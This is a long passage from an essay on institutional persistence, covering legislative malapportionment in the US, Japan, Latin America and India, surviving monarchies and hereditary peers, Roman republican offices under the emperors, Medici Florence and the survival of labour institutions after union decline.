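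After controlling for changes in poverty, income and turnout, the coefficient for the effect of seats on money was 0.17. The working paper describes this as an increase of almost 20 per cent when a county's representation doubles. Because both quantities are logarithms, however, doubling the seats multiplies the money by 2^0.17, or about 1.12, an increase of 12 per cent. The same formula implies a loss of about 8 per cent for a county whose representation fell from 1.65 to 1, and an increase of nearly half for Dade County, which includes Miami and whose representation rose as much as tenfold. The relationship had the expected direction in 47 of the 48 states studied.

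A comparison at one date can't establish that seats bring money, because a county might have both for another reason, such as well-connected politicians or state voters who liked farmers. In that case, taking away its seats would not have changed its money. The courts imposed the same standard on every county, whatever its connections, so a change in a county's money afterwards is much better evidence. Florida's legislature had deadlocked over new districts several times and still used boundaries from the 1920s. The seats a Florida county had in 1960 closely predicted its money at that time but, after accounting for other local conditions, predicted almost nothing about its money twenty years later.

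With this method, any other trend that hurt small rural counties in those years would look like an effect of lost seats, because every county ended near 1 and the size of its change depended only on where it started. Ansolabehere and colleagues tested some alternatives by adding changes in population, race and party support to the calculation, and the coefficient rose slightly, to 0.19. *The Last Shall Be Last*, a later study of six states, found the same rural advantage when it compared districts instead of counties. It also found that districts with many immigrants got less money, a bias that equal populations alone would not remove.

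Rural counties did not recover what they had lost. By around 1980, their old advantage had almost disappeared outside the South. It had also shrunk a great deal in the South, where rural Democrats still dominated many legislatures. The landowners in Acemoglu and Robinson's model could spend money to regain lost power, but these counties were often poorer than the places that gained seats and had less to spend. Their power therefore depended heavily on their seats, just as citizens' power would depend on their votes if rulers no longer needed citizens' work.

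### Japan's reform of 1994

Japan allocated the seats in its lower house in 1947, using a 1946 population count taken after bombing and food shortages had driven millions of people out of the cities. The cities then filled up again. The Liberal Democratic Party, which governed from 1955 and was strongest in the countryside, added some urban seats but took few away from rural districts. In the 1972 election, a vote in the most overrepresented district was worth about five times as much as a vote in the most underrepresented one. In 1976 Japan's Supreme Court held that this disparity violated the constitution but let the election result stand.

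Corruption scandals did more than this ruling to bring about a thorough reform. The Japan Center for International Exchange's *Overview* traces the reform to the Recruit scandal of 1988, in which a company gave politicians shares in return for favours, and to another bribery scandal in 1992. Public anger pushed the Diet, Japan's parliament, to act. The governing party split and lost power in 1993, and early in 1994 the Diet voted to replace multi-member districts with single-member districts and party lists.

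The legislature could therefore end the rural districts' extra representation by itself, but urban voters had failed for decades to get it to do so. It acted when politicians had another reason to rewrite the rules. Farming employed about half of Japan's workers in 1947 and about 6 per cent in 1994. If the rural districts' economic decline is dated from the early 1960s, when industry overtook farming as an employer, they kept their extra seats for at least thirty more years.

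Horiuchi and Saito (2003), in *Reapportionment and Redistribution*, found that the reform made representation more equal than ever. Municipalities in overrepresented districts received more subsidies per person both before and after the reform. When a municipality's seats per person changed, its subsidies changed too. An extra seat also led local governments to borrow more and spend more, largely on public works.

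These results agree with the American ones, but the reform changed more than the number of seats. Under the old system, several members of the same party often competed in one district, and each had a reason to direct money to a small group of supporters. Ending that competition may explain some of the change in subsidies. The American rulings provide better evidence about the effect of seats alone, because most states kept the rest of their electoral systems.

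The reform also left some inequality in place, because it gave every prefecture one seat before dividing the rest by population. In 2011 the Supreme Court found this rule unconstitutional, and the Diet later adopted a new formula that limited the largest district to twice the size of the smallest. Even small population shifts have since pushed some districts past the limit.

### Seats arranged by outgoing rulers in Latin America

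Governments in several Latin American countries designed electoral districts to be unequal. The political scientists David Samuels and Richard Snyder compared 78 countries in 2001 and found that seats in Latin American legislatures were unusually out of proportion to population. In Brazil, the military government increased the weight of small states in 1977, after the opposition had done well in the cities. The democratic constitution of 1988 gives each state between 8 and 70 deputies. São Paulo has 22 per cent of Brazil's people and about 30 per cent of its output, but 14 per cent of its deputies. One vote in Roraima, a thinly populated Amazon state, is worth about eight in São Paulo.

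Bruhn, Gallego and Onorato (2010) argue in *Legislative malapportionment and institutional persistence* that unequal districts, or malapportionment, let the groups that ruled before democracy keep their influence after it. They found that overrepresented districts in Latin America were more likely to vote for parties close to the old rulers, had less political competition and received more money per person from the central government. They also found that malapportionment made a transition to democracy more likely. This fits the coup model, because extra seats let a departing elite's allies block tax increases without relying on voters' promises.

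It is harder here to tell whether extra seats led to extra money. No court equalized these districts all at once, and governments may have sent some of them more money because they were poor or remote.

Unequal districts have also benefited groups that were not in economic decline. After losing a referendum in 1988, Augusto Pinochet's government drew congressional districts in Chile that favoured places where he had done well in the vote, many of them rural. Chile's business owners, who mostly supported the right, were growing richer at the time. The districts protected the political allies of a strong economic group, so the districts' survival is poor evidence that political institutions outlast the economic power behind them.

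In 2015, Chile's Congress replaced the electoral system that Pinochet's government had designed more than 25 years earlier. Changes to electoral law needed the votes of three-fifths of the members. São Paulo faces a similar obstacle in Brazil, where changing the limits on each state's number of deputies requires three-fifths of both chambers, and every state has three seats in the Senate.

### India's freeze on seats

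India's constitution originally required seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, to be reallocated among the states by population after each census. Surya and Sriram (2026), in *Issues for Consideration*, explain that Parliament suspended this in 1976 and fixed each state's number of seats using the 1971 census. In 2001 it extended the freeze until the first census after 2026. The freeze was meant to avoid discouraging states from slowing their population growth.

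Population growth slowed fastest in India's southern states, so they gained representation in the Lok Sabha relative to their population. On the 2011 census, Kerala's share of seats is 1.33 times its share of the population, while the figure for Rajasthan, in the north, is 0.81, so one vote in Kerala is worth about 1.6 in Rajasthan. This gap is small compared with Tennessee's.

The south is more like the Hills in the example than the Plains, because its share of India's people has fallen but its economy has done well. In March 2025 Revanth Reddy, the chief minister of Telangana, asked for the five southern states' share of seats to rise from 24 to 33 per cent to match their share of national output (Mohan 2025, *Southern states reject population formula, seek GDP-based representation*). On his figure, the south's index is about 1.1 by population but only 0.7 by output. The freeze doesn't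 protect rich states as such, however. If seats were reallocated by population, Odisha, which is poorer than average, would lose some, and the much richer Maharashtra would gain some.

In April 2026 the government proposed to enlarge the Lok Sabha and return to allocating seats by population. It wanted new districts in time to reserve a third of the seats for women at the next election, in 2029. The home minister, Amit Shah, assured the south that every state would get 50 per cent more seats, but Business Standard's *What has changed in the new Delimitation Bill compared to April draft?* (2026) notes that the April bill contained no such provision. The constitutional amendment won 298 votes to 230, which was 54 short of the two-thirds it needed. A second version, introduced in November, included the equal increase.

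The table compares the proposals. The figures for allocation by population are projections by Surya and Sriram. In the last column, the southern figures come from Hindustan Times' *Will South India lose Lok Sabha seats after delimitation?* (2026), and the other two are the current seats increased by half.

| | Seats now | Same size of house, by 2011 population | Larger house, by 2011 population | Larger house, 50% more for every state |
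|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil Nadu | 39 | 32 | 48 | 59 |
| Kerala | 20 | 15 | 22 | 30 |
| All five southern states | 129 | 112 | 167 | 195 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 80 | 89 | 133 | 120 |
| Bihar | 40 | 46 | 69 | 60 |

India's Lok Sabha passed the new amendment on 1 December by 363 votes to 166, and the upper house passed it two days later by 177 to 65, according to Outlook India's *Delimitation Bill Passes Rajya Sabha 177-65* (2026). The amendment would freeze each state's share of seats until 2051, while a commission redraws the districts within each state using the 2011 census. In early December it still needed ratification by at least 14 of the 28 state legislatures. That looked likely because the governing alliance ran 20 states, according to Sultan's *Delimitation Bill gets Parliament nod* (2026).

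Southern states kept their advantage even though they hold less than a quarter of the Lok Sabha and the freeze on seat allocation was about to expire. Without an amendment, the constitution would have required seats to be allocated by population again after the next census. Members from the underrepresented states had enough seats to insist on this, but the government needed two-thirds of the votes for its own plans, and some southern parties could supply part of the votes it lacked. The DMK, a leading party in Tamil Nadu, backed the amendment after obtaining written commitments on the state's share of seats, according to Mint's *Rajya Sabha passes Delimitation Bill with 177 votes in favour* (2026).

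The south obtained a new freeze, but not the seats in proportion to economic output that Reddy had demanded. Like Prussia's tax-weighted votes, such seats would protect the south only as long as its economy did well.

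## Monarchies and hereditary chambers that outlived their power

Unlike Prussia's voting classes and Tennessee's rural districts, which held power until they ended, many monarchies and hereditary chambers have survived for generations after losing theirs.

The journalist Walter Bagehot argued in "The Cabinet," the first chapter of *The English Constitution* (1867), that an old constitution has "dignified" parts, which win people's reverence, and "efficient" parts, which do the governing. Queen Victoria headed the dignified part and the prime minister headed the efficient part. On this view, an institution loses its power when it stops governing, even if people still revere it.

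### The British Crown

A bill becomes law in Britain only when the monarch assents to it. The last refusal came in 1708, when Queen Anne rejected a bill on the Scottish militia, according to UK Parliament's list of key dates. (Some books give 1707, because the English year then began on 25 March.) Parliament had changed its mind after passing the bill, according to The Globalist. A French fleet had set out for Scotland, and ministers feared that a militia there might join it. The last monarch to block bills that Parliament still wanted was William III, in the 1690s. In the 1860s, Bagehot wrote that the Queen "must sign her own death-warrant" if both Houses sent it to her.

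The Crown kept its choice of ministers for longer. Bagehot thought that the king had really chosen them a century earlier, though even then the king could no longer choose their policies. Kings could give jobs and pensions to members of Parliament and their friends, and a government with royal backing nearly always won the next election. Parliament began to abolish such posts in 1782, and the Reform Act of 1832 removved many of the small boroughs where favours had counted most. In November 1834 William IV dismissed Lord Melbourne's government, although it had a majority in the Commons, and appointed Sir Robert Peel. Peel called an election, failed to win a majority and resigned in April 1835, and the king had to take Melbourne back.

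No monarch has dismissed a British government since. The power to do so lasted about half a century after Parliament began to cut the patronage behind it, but only three years after the Reform Act.

Monarchs could still sometimes choose between politicians of the same party. Bagehot expected Victoria to have such a choice when the elderly prime minister, Lord Palmerston, died. Elizabeth II had one as late as 1963, because the Conservatives had no formal way of picking a leader until they began electing their leaders in 1965.

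### The House of Lords

Bagehot had called the House of Lords a "subordinate assembly", but the peers could still reject bills, as they did with Irish self-government in 1893. In November 1909 they rejected the Liberal government's budget, which included new taxes on land. They had not rejected a budget for more than two centuries. The Liberals stayed in office after two elections in 1910, with the support of Irish and Labour members, and George V agreed to create hundreds of new peers if the Lords would not give way. In August 1911 the Lords passed the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114.

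The Parliament Act of 1911 let the House of Lords delay money bills by only a month and most other bills by about two years. A second Act reduced the two years to one in 1949. If the landed peers' decline began when farm rents fell in the late 1870s, they kept their veto for a little over thirty years after that.

The Lords' remaining power to delay bills mattered at first. They held up Irish self-government until September 1914, when Britain was already at war. The government suspended the new law as soon as it passed, and it never took effect.

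Hereditary peers kept their seats long after they lost their veto. *House of Lords Act 1999* (2026), a history page on Politics.co.uk, reports that 667 left under that act. Tony Blair's government let 92 others stay temporarily to avoid a rebellion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lords a-leaving* (2026).

This temporary arrangement lasted 26 years. On 5 September 2024, Keir Starmer's government introduced a bill to end it, according to UK Parliament's record of the bill. The bill became law on 18 March 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Royal Assent* (2026). Section 1 of the *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026*, which abolished the remaining seats, came into force on 29 April 2026, after the parliamentary session ended. Nation.Cymru's *Hereditary peerages to go before next King's Speech* (2026) reported that 84 hereditary peers were still sitting in March, half of them Conservatives.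 The government had promised the Conservatives some life peerages, so a few of the 84 could return as life peers.

Most hereditary peers therefore kept their seats for 88 years after the Lords lost its veto, and the last of them for nearly 115.

### Sweden and Greece

Sweden's constitution of 1809 let the king choose his ministers. In February 1914 Gustav V told a crowd of farmers in the palace courtyard that his government planned to spend too little on defence. The government resigned, and he appointed one he preferred. But after the election of 1917 he had to accept a coalition of Liberals and Social Democrats, and since then parliament has decided who governs.

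Sweden's king lost control over the choice of government in 1917, but the constitution did not reflect this until 1974. The new constitution, in force from 1975, gave the speaker of parliament the king's role in appointing prime ministers and ended the king's command of the armed forces. The Social Democrats' programme called for a republic, but in 1971 they had agreed with the other main parties to keep a king without powers.

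In Greece, Constantine II became king in 1964 and quarrelled with the elected prime minister, Georgios Papandreou, over control of the army. The king forced him out in 1965. In April 1967, shortly before an election that Papandreou's party expected to win, a group of colonels seized power. The king tried to overthrow them that December, failed and fled abroad. The colonels abolished the monarchy in 1973, and in December 1974, after democracy had returned, 69 per cent of voters chose to keep the country a republic.

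| Institution | Power lost | Form reduced or abolished | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Crown's veto | About 1708 | Still in law | At least 318 |
| British Crown's choice of government | 1835 | Still in law | At least 191 |
| British hereditary peers | 1911 | 1999 and 2026 | 88 and 115 |
| Swedish king's powers | 1917 | 1974, but the throne remains | 57 |
| Greek monarchy | 1967 | 1973 | About 6 |

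The Swedish king may have kept his throne partly because he had stopped fighting elected governments, while the Greek king was still fighting them shortly before he lost his. But the Greek monarchy was already less secure, since Greeks had abolished and restored it before and had recently fought a civil war.

In *Why Monarchy?*, Gerring, Wig and colleagues (2021) offer a more general explanation of why monarchs lost power. They argue that a royal family was the easiest authority for scattered, isolated people to agree on. Newspapers and radio later let leaders reach and organize the public directly, and kings had no special advantage in doing this.

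*Why Monarchy?* uses data covering the whole world from 1700. It counts a country as a monarchy only while the hereditary ruler has more influence than anyone else, so present-day Britain and Sweden don't qualify. A monarchy therefore ends in the data when its ruler loses that power, even if the throne survives. The number of ruling monarchies held steady until about 1870 and then fell, and republics outnumbered them from about 1910. The paper found no link between a country's income per person and the fall of its monarchy, which counts against the view that monarchs lost power simply because economies modernized.

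Between 1800 and 1920, the odds that a monarchy's system of government would break down in a given year were about 40% lower than a republic's, after adjusting for income, population and other factors. From 1920 to 2006, they were about 50% higher. This fits the theory, but without the cases in which a monarchy became a republic, the later difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The results also don't show that radio was the reason for the change.

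### Why successors keep the form

A monarch without power is little burden to the people who now govern. In *The Functions of Constitutional Monarchy*, Ginsburg, Rodriguez and Weingast compare such a monarchy to insurance. In their model, two parties normally share power peacefully, but in a rare crisis each may try to seize all of it. A monarch who belongs to neither side may then be able to arrange a settlement.

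Suppose two parties divide 100 a year. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it but loses 20 in the fight, so each can expect 30. If the monarch persuades them to split the 100 evenly, each gets 50, a gain of 20. A monarch who succeeds in one crisis out of four is therefore worth 5 to each party per crisis. With one crisis every fifty years, that is 0.1 a year, so each party should be willing to pay up to a thousandth of the total to keep the monarch. The British government paid the royal household £132 million in 2025–26, excluding security, which was about a hundredth of one per cent of public spending.

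The model leaves out the possibility that a monarch will make a crisis worse, as Constantine did. Ginsburg and colleagues also accept that a ceremonial president or a respected court could sometimes do the same job.

Bagehot thought the Crown strengthened the government by making people more willing to obey it. Most of the Queen's subjects, he wrote, believed she ruled by God's grace and knew nothing of the act of Parliament that had given her family the throne. He called George III a "consecrated obstruction" for using that reverence against his own ministers. Once the monarch had left party politics, the same reverence supported whoever was in office. If Bagehot was right, losing power made the Crown safer because it became more useful to the politicians who replaced it. But he based his argument mostly on a low opinion of ordinary people, and Ireland and Finland have had stable democracies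 without a monarch.

Letting a monarch keep the throne can also help make a transfer of power peaceful. According to *Why Monarchies Still Reign* (2023), monarchies are less likely than other autocracies to fall to revolutionary protest, because a ruling monarch can let the country become a democracy without having to give up the throne. Ginsburg and colleagues think keeping the emperor helped Japanese conservatives accept the American occupation after 1945, and even a sweeping land reform.

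Old institutions also survive when people can't agree on what should replace them. The Parliament Act of 1911 opened with a promise to replace the House of Lords with a chamber chosen on a "popular" basis, but politicians never agreed on one. In 2003 the House of Commons voted on seven proposals, from a fully appointed chamber to a fully elected one, and rejected them all. Australians voted in 1999 to keep the monarchy by 55 per cent to 45, although polls suggested that more of them wanted a republic than a monarchy. Many republicans wanted to elect the president directly and voted against a plan that left the choice to Parliament. The last hereditary peers were easier to remove because the House of Lords had more than 700 other members who could carry on its work.

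Elections might survive for similar reasons in a country whose rulers no longer needed its citizens. They cost little to run, they make people more willing to obey the winner, and keeping them avoids the need to agree on a replacement. But these reasons would best protect elections that could no longer remove the rulers, just as the Crown became safest after it stopped choosing governments.

### Whether an empty form can recover power

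The best-known case of a monarch successfully using dormant authority is Spain in February 1981, when armed men took the lower house of parliament hostage and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos had given up most of the powers he had inherited from Franco under the constitution of 1978. The rebels claimed to act in his name, but he appeared on television in uniform, ordered the army back to its barracks and telephoned the generals one by one. Each general needed to know what the others would do, and the broadcast coordinated their expectations, much as a constitution coordinates citizens in Weingast's earlier model.

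Juan Carlos did have some power, however. The constitution made him commander-in-chief, and many officers respected him because Franco had chosen him as successor. He used his authority to rescue an elected government and kept no extra power for himself.

In Australia in 1975, the opposition used its control of the Senate to block the budget of Gough Whitlam's Labor government. The governor-general, Sir John Kerr, who represented the Queen, dismissed Whitlam and appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, on condition that he call an election. The lower house voted no confidence in Fraser, but Kerr dissolved it anyway, and Fraser won the election by a landslide. The dismissal held because the Senate could block the government's funding and voters then endorsed the result. Kerr faced protests for the rest of his term and left office early, and no governor-general has dismissed an Australian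 national government since.

Other institutions have lost a power by trying to use it. The Lords lost their veto after rejecting the 1909 budget. In Denmark, Christian X dismissed his government in 1920 but backed down under the threat of a general strike, and no Danish monarch has tried it again. After Queen Beatrix of the Netherlands intervened in coalition talks in 2010, parliament took over appointing the person who leads them, as Ginsburg and colleagues describe. King Gyanendra of Nepal seized direct rule in 2005, which united the main parties and the Maoist rebels against him, and Nepal became a republic in 2008.

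Thailand is the strongest example of a lasting recovery. A coup in 1932 ended the absolute monarchy, but the coup's leaders, who distrusted one another, kept the king as a figurehead. The recovery began after another coup in 1957, when Field Marshal Sarit Thanarat built up the young king Bhumibol's prestige because his military government needed a source of legitimacy. By 1992 Bhumibol could summon both the prime minister, who had led a coup, and the leader of the protests against him, rebuke them on television and end the violence.

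Japan's emperors had reigned for centuries while military rulers governed. In 1868 opponents of the last of these rulers, the shogun, claimed to be restoring the emperor to power, and they won the civil war that followed. They then governed in his name, and the restoration gave the emperor himself little influence over policy.

The House of Lords keeps one absolute veto, over any bill that would extend a parliament beyond five years. It agreed to such extensions during both world wars, so nobody knows what would happen if it refused. A government that wanted to avoid an election might ignore the refusal, and judges, officials and soldiers would then have to decide whether to obey the government.

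## Republican offices under the Roman emperors

The offices of the Roman Republic kept their names for more than five centuries after Augustus took over its government. He became sole ruler after defeating Mark Antony in 31 BC, and the Roman state still had a consul in AD 541.

### How generals took control before 27 BC

Under the Republic, two consuls led the state and commanded its armies for one-year terms. Ten tribunes protected ordinary citizens and could veto almost any public act. Assemblies of citizens elected these officials and passed laws. The Senate, made up mostly of men who had held office, controlled public spending and decided who would command where.

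Roman citizens' votes never carried equal weight. The assembly that elected consuls had 193 voting units, called centuries. After a reform in the third century BC, the cavalry and the richest class of infantry had 88 of them, while all citizens without property shared one. According to *Geography and the Reform of the Comitia Centuriata* (Tan, 2023), the reform kept the assembly's military character because men of serving age voted first. The material basis of these votes was the military service of property owners who brought their own weapons.

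That basis weakened as wars became longer and more distant. In 107 BC the consul Marius enrolled men without property, though historians now doubt that this was a sharp break. Soldiers increasingly relied on their general for plunder and for land when they retired. The assemblies themselves strengthened the generals. In 67 BC they voted Pompey a three-year command across the Mediterranean against the wishes of most senators, and in 59 BC they gave Julius Caesar five years in Gaul. In 49 BC Caesar used his army to seize Rome.

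Caesar declined the right to appoint most officials, so the people continued to elect them, but Cassius Dio writes in his *Roman History* that Caesar really chose them. Caesar's heir, the future Augustus, raised an army at nineteen with his own money, as he boasted in his *Res Gestae*, the public record of his deeds. He marched on Rome in 43 BC, and the people elected him consul "under pressure of arms", in Dio's words. If the military basis of the citizens' power began to erode in 107 BC and their elections stopped deciding much under Caesar in the 40s BC, the lag between the two was about sixty years.

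### The settlements of 27 and 23 BC

In January 27 BC Augustus announced that he was returning the state to the Senate and people. He then agreed to keep governing part of the empire for ten years. According to Dio, the Senate got back peaceful provinces such as Africa, Asia and Greece, while Augustus kept Gaul, Syria, Egypt and most of Spain. Augustus said he was taking on the dangers himself so that senators could enjoy the best of the empire, but Dio thought his real purpose was to leave them unarmed.

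Under Augustus, the governors of Africa, Macedonia and the Dalmatian coast still had a few of the roughly 28 legions, so Dio exaggerated a little when he wrote that Augustus alone kept soldiers. Augustus kept renewing his temporary command, and in AD 13 he accepted a fifth ten-year term "with seeming reluctance", according to Dio. By AD 14, only the governor of Africa, whom the Senate chose by lot, had a legion that was not under the emperor's own deputies. Caligula took that legion away in about AD 39 because, according to Dio, he feared that a new governor might rebel.

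Augustus had been consul every year since 31 BC, which left only one of the two consulships open to others. In 23 BC he resigned and chose as his replacement Lucius Sestius, who openly honoured the memory of Brutus, one of Caesar's assassins. Dio reports that the Senate then gave Augustus two sets of powers for life. A tribune's power let him veto public acts, propose laws and call the Senate, and he could also put one item before it at each meeting. A proconsul's authority let him overrule any provincial governor, and it did not lapse when he entered Rome.

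Augustus had a tribune's powers without being a tribune, and no later emperor took the title either. Ten other men still served as tribunes each year, and both consulships were usually open to other senators. Later in his reign, consuls often resigned partway through the year so that more men could serve.

Many citizens would have preferred Augustus's title to match his power. They spent the next five years trying to re-elect him consul, according to *Summi fastigii vocabulum*, a study of how emperors used the tribunician title. They left one consulship for 19 BC open for him, as Birley describes in *Q. Lucretius Vespillo (cos. ord. 19)*, but he declined it. The contest to fill the place led to murders. According to Dio, the Senate sent envoys to Augustus, who made one of them consul.

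In *The Deeds of the Divine Augustus* (the *Res Gestae*), Augustus claimed that after 27 BC he had more influence than anyone else but no more power than his colleagues in each office. This is true of the consulship, since the other consul had the same legal powers. But the claim leaves out his command of the legions and the powers he held without an office.

Tacitus wrote in his *Annals* about a century later that Augustus had taken over the functions of the Senate, the officials and the laws, while the officials kept their titles. A century after Tacitus, Dio called the result, strictly speaking, a monarchy. Tacitus regretted the loss of freedom, but scholarship summarized in *Cassius Dio and the Principate* has shown that Dio considered monarchy the only viable form of government. Dio therefore did not mean "monarchy" as an accusation, which makes his agreement with Tacitus more convincing.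 However, both men wrote with knowledge of how later emperors had behaved, which senators in 27 BC did not have.

### When each office lost its power

Some contested elections returned after 27 BC, and historians disagree about how free they were. Augustus nominated some candidates and left other places to the voters, but according to Dio, "nothing was done that did not please Caesar". Yet candidates kept bribing voters, and in 8 BC Augustus made candidates put down a deposit that they would forfeit for bribery. They would hardly have paid for votes that made no difference, so voters could still affect a man's career, even if they no longer had much say over what the government did.

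A law of AD 5 created ten special centuries, or voting groups, in which senators and some of the knights, the next rank of wealthy citizens, voted to select consuls and praetors (senior officials who mainly ran the courts). Historians know of this law, the subject of *The Lex Valeria Cornelia*, only from a bronze tablet called the Tabula Hebana. Tacitus reports that in AD 14 elections moved to the Senate from the Field of Mars, where citizens had voted. He says the people only grumbled, and senators were glad to stop paying bribes and begging for votes.

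The tablet shows that this change was less simple than Tacitus implies. The special centuries increased to fifteen in about AD 19 and to twenty in AD 23, which would have been pointless if only the Senate voted. Perhaps the Senate chose one candidate for each place and the assembly then approved the list. Shotter (1966) points out in *Elections Under Tiberius* that Tacitus was unsure how consular elections worked under Tiberius, Augustus's successor. *Lex tabulae Hebanae = lex Valeria Aurelia* lists an inscription of AD 37 that describes a man whom the Senate had designated consul on Tiberius's recommendation.

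Caligula gave the elections back to the people in AD 38, which delighted the crowd and worried richer citizens, according to Dio. He took them away again the next year. Dio blames the voters for having lost the habit of acting as free citizens. But he also says that there were rarely more candidates than places, and that when there were, the candidates settled the result among themselves. They had little reason to court voters because their later careers depended on the emperor.

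By 12 BC few men wanted to be tribune because, according to the historian Cassius Dio, the office had lost its power. Augustus therefore told officials to nominate rich knights for the people to choose from. The assemblies still passed laws, including Augustus's marriage laws of 18 BC, but only when he approved. The last law an assembly is known to have passed distributed land under Nerva, emperor from AD 96 to 98. By then emperors mostly made law through their own edicts and decrees of the Senate.

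The Senate's control of money faded more gradually. From 23 BC, two praetors managed the main public treasury. Augustus repeatedly topped it up from his own fortune, and in AD 6 he set up a separate fund for soldiers' pensions. In AD 56, Nero replaced the officials in charge of the main treasury with men of his own choice.

| Function | Effective power lost | Form lasted until at least | Approximate years between |
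|---|---|---|---|
| Consuls' leadership of the state | 27 BC | AD 541 | 570 |
| Tribunes' independent veto | 23 BC | 300s | More than 300 |
| Lawmaking by assemblies | 27 BC | 96–98 | 120 |
| Citizens' choice of consuls | AD 14 | Early 200s | 200 |
| Senate's control of the treasury | AD 56 at the latest | Early 200s | 150 |

In most cases, the dates in the second column mark the end of a decline, since Caesar and his successors had already ignored many of these powers. In the early third century, candidates still appeared before an assembly to keep up the appearance of an election. By the sixth century, a consul's main duty was to pay for lavish games. Justinian stopped appointing private citizens as consuls after 541, and later emperors took the title themselves.

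### Disguise or bargain

The eighteenth-century historian Edward Gibbon thought that Augustus had disguised an absolute monarchy as a republic. Ronald Syme's *The Roman Revolution* (1939) similarly described the constitution as a screen for the victorious party's hold on power. On this reading, keeping the old names helped Augustus avoid the fate of Caesar, whom senators killed within weeks of his accepting the title of dictator for life.

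Other historians think the senators got real benefits in return. They governed provinces and commanded most of the emperor's legions, and the Senate sat as a court. Dio records that Augustus prepared laws with a council that included the consuls and fifteen senators chosen by lot every six months. Andrew Wallace-Hadrill argued in 1982 that an emperor who behaved like a fellow citizen confirmed the upper classes' rank and won their support. Even Tacitus, who despised the arrangement, says that the surviving nobles gained wealth and promotion from it and preferred its safety to the dangers of the past.

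Security was the weakest part of the bargain. Senators died in treason trials under Tiberius and Domitian, and they had no lawful way to remove an emperor. In AD 41, officers of the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's bodyguard, murdered Caligula. *Δημοκρατεῖσθαι or μοναρχεῖσθαι, That is the Question*, which studies Dio's account, describes the Senate as divided over whether to end the rule of emperors. The Guard had already chosen Caligula's uncle Claudius, who promised each man 15,000 sesterces, many times a legionary's yearly pay. The few troops supporting the Senate soon deserted it, and the senators, who could not stop soldiers from choosing an emperor, voted Claudius the powers that made his position lawful.

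The two readings are compatible, because the republican forms could hide who governed while giving senators good careers. Emperors needed experienced men to run the provinces, and senators kept military commands for nearly three centuries. In the 260s Gallienus began giving command of the legions to career soldiers. Senators kept their rank and estates, but emperors no longer needed them to lead armies.

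### What ordinary citizens kept

In 2 BC a little over 200,000 men in the city of Rome were entitled to free grain. They also got games and occasional gifts of money. They were a small minority of Roman citizens, since the census of AD 14 counted 4.9 million. Most of the others lived too far away to vote or collect grain.

People in Rome no longer had a meaningful vote, but they could still put pressure on an emperor. During a grain shortage in AD 51, a crowd surrounded Claudius in the Forum and pelted him with crusts. He then offered to cover merchants' losses from storms if they shipped grain in winter. Emperors kept giving out free food in Rome for centuries, partly because hungry crowds near the palace were dangerous. Citizens' legal privileges did not last as long. By the second century, courts were giving poor citizens punishments once used mostly on slaves and foreigners, while richer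 citizens escaped them.

Rome is evidence of how long elections can continue without much effect, an outcome that some writers on AI warn about. It is a poor guide to how long a modern electorate could keep its power after losing its economic importance. The decisive change in Rome was that generals, and then emperors, gained control of the armies, and poor citizens had never had an equal vote.

### Florence under the Medici

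Florence filled its highest offices by drawing names from bags. Its government, the Signoria, had nine members who served for two months at a time. After Cosimo de' Medici returned from exile in 1434, his allies controlled the officials who filled the bags, and for long periods these officials put in only a few names they trusted. Cosimo, who headed Europe's largest bank, held the top post in the Signoria for six months of the thirty years he dominated the city.

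The offices still had some power. In 1465 the city's councils went back to the ordinary method of drawing names for office, and the Medici reversed this the next year with the help of armed supporters. Their bank was already in decline, and by 1494 it was close to collapse. The family's political control therefore outlasted its best years in business by about three decades, and public money helped make up for the bank's decline.

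When a French army invaded in 1494, Florentines drove out the Medici and set up a Great Council of more than 3,000 citizens. The republic's offices recovered real power after sixty years because the Medici had controlled who was chosen for office but lacked an army strong enough to hold the city. Spanish troops brought the family back in 1512. Florentines expelled them again in 1527, and Emperor Charles V's army restored them in 1530 after a ten-month siege. With the emperor's army behind them, the Medici had less need of republican forms, and in 1532 a new constitution abolished the Signoria and made Alessandro de' Medici duke.

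## Bargaining coverage and labour law after the decline of unions

Roman citizens' votes had force because citizens served as soldiers, and lost it after generals found other soldiers. Industrial workers had power because they could stop production, and between 1918 and the 1970s they used it to win bargaining rights, industry-wide agreements, elected works councils and seats on company boards. Union membership has since fallen in most rich countries, but many of these institutions survive. Researchers can use labour statistics to track membership and the institutions separately.

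### How strikes became law

In a large factory, each stage of production depends on the one before, so a few people can stop the work of many. At the end of 1936 a few thousand workers occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, and idled more than 100,000 others. The company recognized their union after 44 days. Miners and railway workers could do still more damage, because other industries needed coal and transport.

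Employers and governments made their largest concessions when strikes coincided with political danger. In November 1918, during a revolution, German industrialists recognized trade unions, accepted an eight-hour day and agreed to bargain industry by industry (Bellmann, Dustmann and Fitzenberger 2026, *Collective Bargaining in Germany*). In 1920, Germany passed a law on works councils, which employees elect to represent them inside a firm. In 1936, during a strike wave of nearly two million workers, France passed a law that let the government extend an industry's agreement to employers who had not signed it. Swedish unions and employers settled their basic rules for bargaining in 1938.

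West German miners and steelworkers threatened to strike in 1951 and won a law giving employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of coal and steel companies. Germany closed its last hard-coal mine in 2018. The 1951 law is still in force, though few companies now fall under it. A 1976 law gives employees half the seats on the boards of other companies with more than 2,000 workers, but shareholders can choose the chairman, who has a tie-breaking vote.

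In the United States, the law protected unions before they had gained most of their members. In 1935, when Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act to protect the right to organize and bargain, only about one employee in eight belonged to a union. Ten years later, about a third did. The law and workers' strike power strengthened each other.

### Membership and coverage

Union density is the share of employees who are union members. Bargaining coverage is the share whose pay and conditions come under a collective agreement, whether or not they are members. Across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, density halved from 30 per cent in 1985 to 15 per cent in 2023–24, according to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*. Coverage fell by less than a third, from 47 per cent to about 34.

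| Country | Density near its peak | Latest density | Coverage in the early 1980s | Latest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 33% (mid-1950s) | 10.0% (2025) | 23% | 11.2% (2025) |
| Britain | Just over 50% (1979) | 22.4% (2025) | About 70% | 39.9% or 26.1% (2025) |
| Germany | 41% (1950) | 13% (2024) | About 85% | 49% (2023) |
| France | About 30% (late 1940s) | Under 10% | Over 80% | 98% |
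| Sweden | 85% (1993) | 66% (2025) | Over 80% | 88% (2025) |

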